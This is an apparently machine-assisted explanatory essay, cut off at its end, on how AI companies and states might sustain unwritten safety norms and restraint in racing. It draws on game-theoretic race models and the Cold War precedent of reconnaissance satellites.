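# Unwritten Norms in AI Safety: How Companies and States Coordinate Before Formal Agreement

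## What an unwritten norm is and how to recognise one

An unwritten or tacit norm is a practice that several parties follow partly because each expects the others to follow it, without having agreed to it. Neighbours and firms in the same trade have such norms, and hostile states have kept to some even during wars. In AI safety, the idea applies to rival companies and governments that handle a dangerous technology in similar ways before any contract or treaty obliges them to. For example, companies publish safety policies, report test results and let outsiders estimate how much computing power they own. People disagree about whether these habits are norms, because a practice that each party follows for its own reasons can look exactly like one that each follows because the others do.

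### The parties and their vocabulary

The companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In the United States they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI; DeepSeek is a Chinese example. The US and Chinese governments make rules for these companies, and each also watches the other's AI industry as a strategic rival. Outside evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and the Future of Life Institute, which grades companies on their safety practices.

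Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in large data centres, that a developer uses to train and run its models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists growth in compute, better algorithms and larger datasets among the drivers of recent progress. A rival's stock of chips is therefore a rough guide to what it can build. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

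A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what safeguards those capabilities require. The first frameworks appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined them later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that have done so. A system card is a narrower document that a developer publishes with a particular model, giving the model's test results and safeguards.

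### From coincidence to contract

Similar behaviour can rest on very different foundations. The six steps below run from no commitment at all to a legally binding one.

1. Coincidence of interests. When it rains, people open umbrellas. The philosopher Bicchieri, in *Diagnosing Norms*, calls this kind of pattern a custom: people act alike because they have the same need, and nobody folds an umbrella on seeing the neighbours fold theirs.

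2. Convention. Everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition that David Lewis gave in 1969. A regularity is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to, everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, everyone wants full conformity so long as all but one conform, and some other regularity would have served instead. All of this must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right on 3 September 1967 without much trouble, presumably because nobody wished to be the last driver on the left.

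3. Tacit norm. Two academics swap houses every summer, and each leaves the other's house clean although leaving a mess would be easier. They agreed on the swap; neither has ever mentioned the cleaning. The house swap comes from the economist Robert Sugden, who counts the tidiness as a convention too. Lewis's definition leaves it out, because on any single visit the guest would do better as the one exception. A driver has no such temptation.

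4. Public unilateral pledge. A woman tells a residents' meeting that she will no longer mow her lawn on Sundays. Nobody has promised her anything in return, but her neighbours now know what to hold her to.

5. Informal agreement. Two nurses agree by email to cover each other's shifts. They have it in writing and it is still informal: as the Acronym Institute explains for arms control, what separates formal from informal agreements is legal force, not ink.

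6. Formal agreement. A landlord and a tenant sign a lease, and either can take the other to court over it. States sign treaties, though they have no comparably effective court to go to.

The steps rank commitments by how explicit they are, not by how well they hold. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first printed in 1960, the economist Schelling (2005) doubted that a written document would add much to the unspoken restraint on using nuclear weapons in a limited war. A limit may be more convincing when keeping it is visibly in the enemy's own interest than when it depends on a signed agreement.

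A published safety framework is a public unilateral pledge, but the expectation that rivals will publish one too, and keep to it when that is inconvenient, may be unspoken. Even that expectation has become partly explicit. The Seoul promises brought publication close to an informal agreement, and *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require frontier developers to publish frameworks and follow them. The European Union's code of practice puts similar obligations on its signatories. In 2026 developers also made voluntary commitments at the White House to four layers of safety controls and audits, which, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), carry no penalties. So a tacit norm, if one exists, is more likely to concern how strict companies make their frameworks and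 how faithfully they apply them than whether they publish them.

### Telling coordination from coincidence

The most important question is whether a party would act differently if the others stopped, and counting how many follow a practice cannot answer it. Philadelphians wear coats in winter and expect other Philadelphians to do the same, but that expectation is not why they wear them. Bicchieri used to see computer students at Carnegie Mellon cross the snow in shorts and flip-flops, and nobody else gave up their coat as a result. She proposes an experiment that changes what people believe about others and then observes what they do. Where no one can run the experiment, the next best option is to ask people what they would do if most of those who matter to them behaved otherwise. Schelling thought the nuclear test moratorium of the time met this criterion. The United States and the Soviet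 Union had stopped testing without a formal agreement, each was giving up improvements to its weapons, and each would probably have resumed if the other had.

A practice is more likely to reflect an unwritten norm if a party gives something up to follow it. If the practice benefits the party anyway, a rival's cooperation isn't needed to explain it. The political scientist Lipson, in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), writes that in tacit cooperation each side takes a risk in the expectation that the other is taking an equivalent one. Stable expectations alone are weak evidence of a norm, because they also form when each side is simply doing what suits it best. But a sacrifice doesn't prove coordination either. Some people keep strict dietary laws at real inconvenience whether or not anyone else does, and a company might accept the burden of safety measures out of similar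 conviction.

One sign of an unwritten norm is that others react when someone breaks it. The psychologist Stanley Milgram sent students to push into queues at ticket counters, and in more than half of the cases people objected, with anything from dirty looks to shoves. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is common too, but nobody objects when a stranger goes without one. It matters who objects, since anger from journalists is evidence of what journalists expect, not of what rival developers expect of each other. Silence is weaker evidence against a norm than it seems, because people could in principle keep a convention of Lewis's sort without ever punishing anyone for leaving it, as the philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued.

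The reaction also helps to distinguish coordination from imitation, which is easily mistaken for it. Fund managers often make similar investments because a manager who loses money along with everyone else attracts less blame. Their choices depend on what others do, but the managers being copied don't expect others to follow them and wouldn't complain if they didn't.

In an invented case, two developers, Alder and Birch, each hold back every new model for two weeks while an outside laboratory tests it, and then publish the results. They have never discussed this practice. Then Birch skips the wait because it is in a hurry.

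Suppose Alder keeps its two-week wait because its hospital customers refuse to buy an untested model, so the wait pays for itself, and nobody at Alder remarks on what Birch did. Then the shared practice was a coincidence of interests. Suppose instead that the wait has been losing Alder customers, and its managers accepted the loss because Birch was accepting it too. If they criticise Birch in public, drop their own wait, and bring it back once Birch does, the practice was a tacit norm. If Alder had only ever copied a larger company and drops the wait without comment, it was imitation. Until the spring, an outsider would have seen two companies waiting two weeks and publishing results in all three cases.

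An investigator therefore learns most from breaches, or from documents in which a company states its conditions in advance. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found such conditions in some frameworks, which allow a company to lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. These clauses are direct evidence that some companies' written policies depend on what rivals do, but they don't yet show a norm, because a company could write one without expecting anything of its competitors.

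### Why parties leave a norm unspoken

One attraction of leaving a norm unwritten is deniability. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) gives the example of a driver who hints at a bribe. A corrupt police officer can take the hint, but an honest one cannot prove that the driver offered anything. Silence can also make it easier to let something pass. A professor who ignores a student's phone loses little authority, because the professor may not have noticed it, whereas a student holding up a newspaper is harder to overlook.

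Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, tested a version of this in three survey experiments with the American public. Participants read an invented story in which Iran or Qatar attacked US commercial ships, with evidence of who was responsible. In some versions the attacker admitted the attack, and in others it denied it. Participants who read the denial were less supportive of escalation, even though the evidence contradicted it. An earlier experiment by other researchers, about an explosion at a NATO base, had found no significant effect, and both studies concern public opinion about hostile acts rather than company safety policy. Still, Bloch and McManus's results make it plausible that leaving an act unacknowledged changes the pressure to respond.

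That pressure often comes from critics at home. Soviet pilots fought American pilots in the Korean War, and the US government detected them but kept the secret for decades, according to a Lawfare review of Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* summarises Carson's explanation that both governments feared hawkish publics would push them into a wider war. Domestic politics can favour the less formal option even when leaders speak publicly. Ronald Reagan campaigned against SALT II, an unratified treaty limiting US and Soviet nuclear weapons, and kept criticising it as president. But in May 1982 he said the United States would not undercut existing arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

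Companies also face legal risk. A Lawfare article on AI safety cooperation surveys the antitrust concerns that arise when competing laboratories work together.

The last reason is that parties who leave a norm unspoken don't have to settle its exact terms. Negotiators needed eight years for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and seven for SALT II, which the US Senate never ratified, whereas a party can observe a rival's conduct at once. Downs and Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* defines tacit bargaining as a state's attempt to influence another's choices through its own behaviour instead of diplomatic exchanges.

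The drawback of leaving a norm unwritten is that nobody can be sure what it is. Lipson gives the example of the American and Israeli intelligence services, which share information and also spy on each other. Both sides tolerate some spying, but the limit is unclear. American officials thought that planting an agent inside the other government went too far, and even the written accords between the two countries left room for doubt. Schelling described the unspoken limits of Cold War conflicts as "uncertain and insecure", with nobody even nominally committed to them, and concluded that such limits need to be simple. Two enemies can converge on using no nuclear weapons much more easily than on using only a few small ones. By the same reasoning, rival developers should find it fairly easy to converge on publishing a framework, since anyone can check whether they have done so, and much harder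 to converge on publishing an adequate one.

### Three practices and three readings of them

Three practices in AI look like candidates for tacit norms. The first is open-source intelligence on compute. Researchers estimate a developer's computing power from satellite images, permits, company filings and other material that anyone may lawfully obtain, and developers and governments mostly let them. (In 1960 Schelling could only wonder whether the superpowers would come to leave each other's reconnaissance satellites alone.) The second is that developers publish safety frameworks, and the third is that they report benchmark scores and safety test results.

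None of these practices directly limits how fast anyone builds more capable AI, and that speed may account for most of the danger. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, racing laboratories face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Making each of them devote a 25 percent share to safety lowers that chance to 53.6 percent, while choosing one common pace for all of them lowers it to 4.1 percent. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the gap between the two remedies is a reason not to expect too much of disclosure alone.

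The practices can be read as real coordination or as mere self-interest. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, supports the first reading by arguing that developers are more likely to take precautions when they are confident that their competitors will do the same. It also supports the second by noting that people wouldn't pay much for a car without working brakes. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) adds fear of costly regulation as a private motive for safety work, but warns that competition may distort the calculation. Timing gives the self-interest reading some support, since five large developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

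The same index also gives some support to the third reading, public relations, because it finds that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. But weak content fits the other readings nearly as well. Companies that are coordinating may have converged only on the part that is easy to see, and a self-interested company would do no more than its customers and regulators ask. Different readings may also fit different companies. Bicchieri points out that the same practice can be a custom in one population and a social norm in another. One developer may well publish test reports because its customers insist on them, while a competitor publishes them too but would stop if the others did.

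## How restraint can last without an agreement

For restraint to last without an agreement, rivals must arrive at the same limit without discussing it, and each must keep finding it better to observe the limit than to break it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, gives fairly exact conditions for this. Its results conflict on whether rivals race less when they can see each other's progress.

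### Arriving at the same limit

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two had made no plan and could not communicate. Most picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. He called this kind of solution a focal point, meaning that it stands out enough for each party to expect the other to choose it.

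Rival developers could converge on two weeks of testing because it is a round figure, even if a dangerous model needs three months.

Developers may also want different limits. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* uses the textbook example of two concertgoers who would both rather go together than alone, though one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Two developers might likewise both want a common limit but disagree about whether to restrict computing power or releases. A focal point can settle which limit they adopt, since both prefer either one to none. If they face the choice repeatedly, though, each has a reason to hold out for its favourite.

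Without talks, states have to signal their intentions through their actions. Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, describe a state at war that refrains from bombing non-military targets, hoping its opponent will do the same. They also cite a more elaborate proposal that the physicist Richard Garwin made in 1985. The United States would build 400 small missiles but temporarily halve its existing forces, sending half its submarines to the Antarctic and piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos. It would then invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks, and make the cuts permanent if it did. The move would have been expensive and easy to see, and the United States could have reversed it if the Soviet Union did not follow.

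Most gestures are harder to read. A company that delays a model for safety reasons looks much like a company whose model isn't ready. Downs and Rocke allowed for such misreadings in their computer simulations of an arms race by giving states a biased view of each other's moves, and they remark that a larger bias makes tacit bargaining almost impossible. To see why, suppose each side sees only four fifths of the other's restraint and matches what it sees. A cut of ten units then draws a cut of eight, which draws one of 6.4, and by the tenth response the cut is only about one unit. Some of the simulated states are also cautious, and answer a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. That protects them from exploitation, but a rival may mistake the smaller gesture for bad faith.

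### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether restraint needs any enforcement depends on what a party would gain by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual view as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field.) In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

| | B holds back | B races |
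|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back.

If the payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because a hurried winner may well cause a disaster that ruins it too, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but either can catch a hare alone. If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too, even without a threat. But holding back alone has a payoff of zero, so two parties who both prefer mutual restraint may still race if they doubt each other. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 80 percent likely to do so.

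A race can arise in either game, so its existence doesn't show which one the parties are playing. As Downs and Rocke point out, an arms race requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to cutting back alone. Which game the parties are in depends largely on how dangerous they believe racing to be. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose technical progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further progress, each firm wants to continue regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

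The leaders of some developers have described the second kind of preference. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that he would prefer it. These statements were easy to make, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A company also has reason to underrate the danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each laboratory counts only its own share of the disaster risk that its speed adds. Companies can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even when the risk to everyone is high enough that restraint would be better for the world.

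The two games can also overlap. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the effective disaster rate is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain joint restraint permanently. Above 1, joint restraint is stable and racing by both firms is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

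In an example with the rate set at 0.9, a leader slows down in the hope that its rival will too, but the rival keeps racing. If the leader starts racing again once the rival catches up, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

### When the future pays for restraint

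In a prisoner's dilemma played once, restraint fails. If the parties meet repeatedly, the loss of future cooperation can outweigh the gain from a breach. Suppose each party gets R = 3 per period when both hold back and P = 1 when both race. If only one races, it gets T = 5 and the other gets less than 1. Let d be the weight a party gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. If d = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next period is worth 2.7 today.

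Each party follows a simple rule: hold back until the other breaks restraint, then race for ever. Game theorists call this grim trigger. Suppose that a breach goes unseen for k periods. A party that never breaks restraint collects

R + Rd + Rd² + … = R / (1 − d).

A party that breaks it collects T for k periods and P in every period after that, which comes to

[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] / (1 − d).

Restraint holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − (T − P)d^k, and rearranging gives

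d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. A party needs a d of at least 0.5 if its rival would notice a breach after one period, and at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84, if the rival would take four periods. The table also shows the case where a breach wins a decisive lead worth T = 20 per period.

| Periods before the rival notices | Lowest d that sustains restraint, T = 5 | Lowest d that sustains restraint, T = 20 |
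|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The faster rivals can detect a breach, the less patient they need to be for restraint to last, which is one reason outside estimates of a rival's computing power matter. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where rivals cannot see a new model until its developer deploys it. At intermediate levels of risk, grim trigger sustains restraint only if the delay between building and deploying a model is short enough, but at high enough risk, restraint can survive any delay. They suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal progress.

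Even the T = 20 column assumes, in restraint's favor, that the cheat's payoff falls back to 1 once its rival responds. A firm that has raced in secret may keep its head start. If it still earns 3 or more per period after the rival responds, the punishment leaves it no worse off than compliance would have, and no value of d below 1 is high enough to deter it. The extreme case is what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to permit complete world domination. They doubt that winning the race would provide one. Whether they are right matters, because a party that expects such an advantage has little reason to fear retaliation.

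The chance that the race will soon end also lowers d, because a party gives less weight to future cooperation that may never happen. Suppose a period is a month, a party would otherwise weight next month at 0.99, and the race has a 5 percent chance of ending in any month. Then d is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. If a breach takes four months to detect, that is enough to sustain restraint when T is 5, but not when T is 20 and a breach wins a decisive lead. For restraint to hold, the race must be expected to last at least about seven months in the first case and about 57 months in the second. A known final date would be worse. Nobody could punish a breach in the last month, so both sides would race then. Neither would then have anything to lose by racing in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

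Racing shortens the game. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on speed, they take 69 months. If these were the average lengths of a race that might end in any month, d would be about 0.94 in the fast race, below the 0.97 needed for restraint when a decisive lead is at stake, and about 0.98 in the slow one, just above it. The comparison is rough because the paper's model has fixed dates, but it suggests that slow development may be able to sustain itself in conditions where a race already under way cannot slow down.

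### False alarms and forgiveness

So far, a party may notice a breach late but never sees one that didn't happen. Suppose that in each period there is a 5 percent chance that one side mistakes compliance for a breach. Under grim trigger, the first mistake ends restraint for good, which happens after 20 periods on average (1 divided by 0.05). With d = 0.95, unbroken restraint is worth 60 to each party and permanent racing is worth 20. False alarms lower the value of restraint to about 40, which removes about half its advantage over racing.

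The obvious remedy is to punish a breach by racing for a limited time and then return to restraint. The greater the temptation to breach, the longer the punishment must last. With T = 5, d = 0.95 and four periods to detection, six periods of racing are enough to deter a breach if there are no false alarms. False alarms make restraint worth less, so the punishment must last longer, about ten periods. The parties would then alternate, on average, between 20 periods of restraint and ten of racing, and spend a third of their time punishing breaches that never took place. That is still much better than racing for ever. When a breach wins a decisive lead worth T = 20, temporary punishment is hardly practical. Even at d = 0.98 and without false alarms, it would have to last 63 periods.

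A party can also wait for more evidence. If it responds only to two alarms in a row, and each false alarm is independent of the last, it punishes by mistake once in 420 periods on average instead of once in 20. A real cheat then goes unanswered for one more period, but this raises the necessary d only from 0.84 to 0.87 when T is 5, so waiting seems worthwhile.

Errors in watching a rival are unlikely to be independent. An analyst who overestimates a competitor's data centre this quarter will probably do so again next quarter, using the same photographs and assumptions. Downs and Rocke's simulations include a similar bias, in which a suspicious state misjudges its rival in the same direction every time. Waiting for a second alarm does little to guard against such errors. A party may do better to state in advance what it will treat as a breach, as some companies partly do in the clauses of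 their safety frameworks that depend on what competitors do.

### More than two parties

More parties make each of these steps harder. They have to converge on one limit, even though they may prefer different ones, and all of them must value the future enough to keep to it. If each party independently has a 90 percent chance of being patient enough, the chance that all of them are is 81 percent for two parties and 59 percent for five.

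False alarms also become more frequent as the number of companies grows. Two companies form one pair that monitor each other, while five form ten pairs. If each pair has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per period, and any alarm sets off a general race, restraint among five companies lasts about two and a half periods on average. The companies could tolerate more suspicious behavior before responding, but a company that was really cheating would then have more time before the others reacted.

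Punishment is also harder to aim when there are more than two companies. If one of five breaks restraint and another responds by racing again, the response also hurts the other three, which may have done nothing wrong. Punishing hurts the company that does it too, so each would prefer to leave it to someone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds a related weakness in leading by example. When one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would if every laboratory had to keep to that pace. In the paper's calibrated cases, total risk rises as more laboratories join the race.

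### Whether seeing a rival's progress calms a race

In the repeated game, more information about conduct helps, because a party can respond sooner to a breach and make fewer mistakes. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build AI and found that the danger can increase when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

In the model, several teams race once to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 −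 e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors compare three situations. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all choose the same level of safety. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. When every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, meaning that each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

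The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Setting | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but companies that constantly test their own models can't realistically remain ignorant. Their practical choice is between the last two columns. Publishing everyone's capabilities raises the risk in the first two rows but lowers it in the third, because there enmity is moderate and differences in capability are small relative to what a team can gain by skimping on safety.

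Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, object to the assumption that the highest score always wins, because research involves luck. They keep most of the model but replace the several teams with two states and make the probability of winning rise smoothly with a state's lead. A decisiveness parameter, m, controls how steeply it rises. A state that is half a unit ahead wins about 62 percent of the time when m = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time when m = 10, which is close to the original assumption.

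This change reverses the result for many races. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to win. When luck plays a large part, the first effect is stronger, and public information about capabilities is safer than private information. Public information makes things worse only in highly decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignorance with the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued partly out of fear of a German bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

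A visible gap has a calming effect only if the party far behind accepts its position, and it may not. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a leading and a lagging state. When the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and his co-authors summarise a version of that work as finding that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. Players risk far less than a company or a government does, so the experiment is modest evidence about either, but it counts against assuming that a visible gap will calm the party that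 is behind.

These models are consistent with the repeated game because they concern a different kind of information. In the one-off races, a party learns how capable its rival is, and there is no later round in which to reward restraint or punish a breach. In the repeated game, it learns whether its rival has kept to the norm. Seeing conduct supports restraint, while seeing capability can support or undermine it. AI makes this difficult because the same evidence often reveals both. A new data centre may show that a rival has broken a limit on computing power, as well as how close the rival is to winning.

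Faster news about a rival's conduct can also make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models firms that learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, and that aren't sure the rival would ever stop. If the delay is long enough, endless racing becomes self-enforcing, because a firm that stopped would stand still for too long while its rival kept going. Shortening the delay removes that outcome, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. At middling levels of trust, better transparency can therefore rule out an early stop, and still better transparency can make one possible again.

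Sharing research would encourage more restraint than merely observing it. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and their findings also reach foreign rivals.

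### Showing enough without showing too much

Even parties who would benefit from being watched may refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state could always prove its compliance by letting its rival look wherever it liked. States seldom do so, because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons can also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other watches. There is a minimum level of openness, because the chance of detecting a violation has to be high enough to deter cheating. There is also a maximum, because openness improves the watcher's prospects in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, however much both sides would save by not arming. If openness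 revealed nothing of military value, some level of monitoring would always be enough to deter cheating, however tempting it was.

Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This made it look as if the programmes were continuing. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, whereas France insisted on them to check on Germany. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which states could count through espionage, without inspections.

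Coe and Vaynman write about negotiated deals, but parties to an unwritten norm, like the parties to those warship limits, have no inspectors and must rely on what they can observe for themselves. This suggests that tacit restraint will last mainly where violations are large and easy to distinguish from innocent activity. The theory may even be optimistic, because in the model a watcher can miss a violation but never detects one that did not happen.

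AI fits the theory awkwardly. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is fairly easy to watch, because it is a physical installation that draws a great deal of power. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research and military programmes. A monitor checking whether a training run exceeded a limit could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips and how a company organises its most valuable work.

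Daley thinks better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily solve this. Tools that make cheating easier to detect also extract more secrets from harmless records, so a cautious party will hand over fewer records. How much doubt is acceptable then becomes a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither figure came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

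## The precedent of reconnaissance satellites, 1955 to 1978

In early 1963, while Moscow and Washington were negotiating over inspections for a nuclear test ban, American satellites were photographing Soviet territory from orbit. The Soviet government knew this and left the satellites alone. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that forbade interference with them, without using the word "satellite". This is the best-documented case of unspoken tolerance becoming a written rule, but most of the record is American because, as Muszyński-Sulima notes in *Cold War in Space* (2023), the Russian archives remain mostly classified.

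### From Open Skies to Corona

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. He hoped the plan, known as Open Skies, would assure each side that the other was not preparing for war. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) dates the definitive Soviet rejection to 4 August, two weeks later. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called the plan an espionage plot.

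The Soviet Union had reasons to refuse an exchange of flights. According to Muszyński-Sulima, Soviet agents easily got inside American institutions, whereas the United States knew so little about the Soviet Union that its best maps of some regions dated from Tsarist times. The exchange would therefore have taught the Americans far more than it taught the Soviets. Sislin and Caddell (2017), in *From U-2 to CORONA*, add that Soviet leaders wanted to hide their strategic weaknesses. They also remembered June 1941, when the German air force photographed its targets before devastating the Soviet air force. Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control would predict this refusal, since the weaker side had more to fear from what inspectors might learn than it could gain from inspecting.

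The United States photographed the Soviet Union anyway. The Air Force released 516 balloons with cameras, recovered 54 and got useful pictures from 34. The CIA's U-2 aircraft did much better because it flew above the reach of Soviet fighters and missiles. Soviet radar tracked the flights from the beginning, but accounts differ on whether Moscow protested. Sislin and Caddell write that it did and that Eisenhower kept approving flights regardless. Muszyński-Sulima writes that it never officially protested, for fear of humiliating its air defence troops. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down a U-2, and the Soviets captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Khrushchev made the capture public and demanded an apology, and Eisenhower approved no more flights over the Soviet Union.

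At a summit in Paris that month, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, told Khrushchev that Soviet satellites were crossing France without permission and that he was not complaining. Khrushchev replied that he minded only overflights with a man on board. Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes.

The Soviet Union was badly placed to object to satellites. Sputnik 1, which it launched on 4 October 1957, had crossed other countries without asking any of them. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, the US deputy secretary of defense, pointed out with satisfaction that this had helped to establish orbital space as international. (One Soviet scholar argued that Sputnik did not fly over anybody, because the countries rotated beneath it.)

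After a dozen failed missions, the CIA's Corona programme returned its first pictures of the Soviet Union on 19 August 1960. The satellite dropped its film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in mid-air. The next day's *New York Times* reported the recovery and the prison sentence of the U-2 pilot Gary Powers on its front page as unrelated stories, because the government had presented the launch as science. According to *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007), that one-day mission produced more imagery of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 flights. In February 1960 the CIA had expected the Soviet Union to have between 140 and 200 intercontinental missiles by 1961. Corona's photographs led it to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

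### How the protests faded

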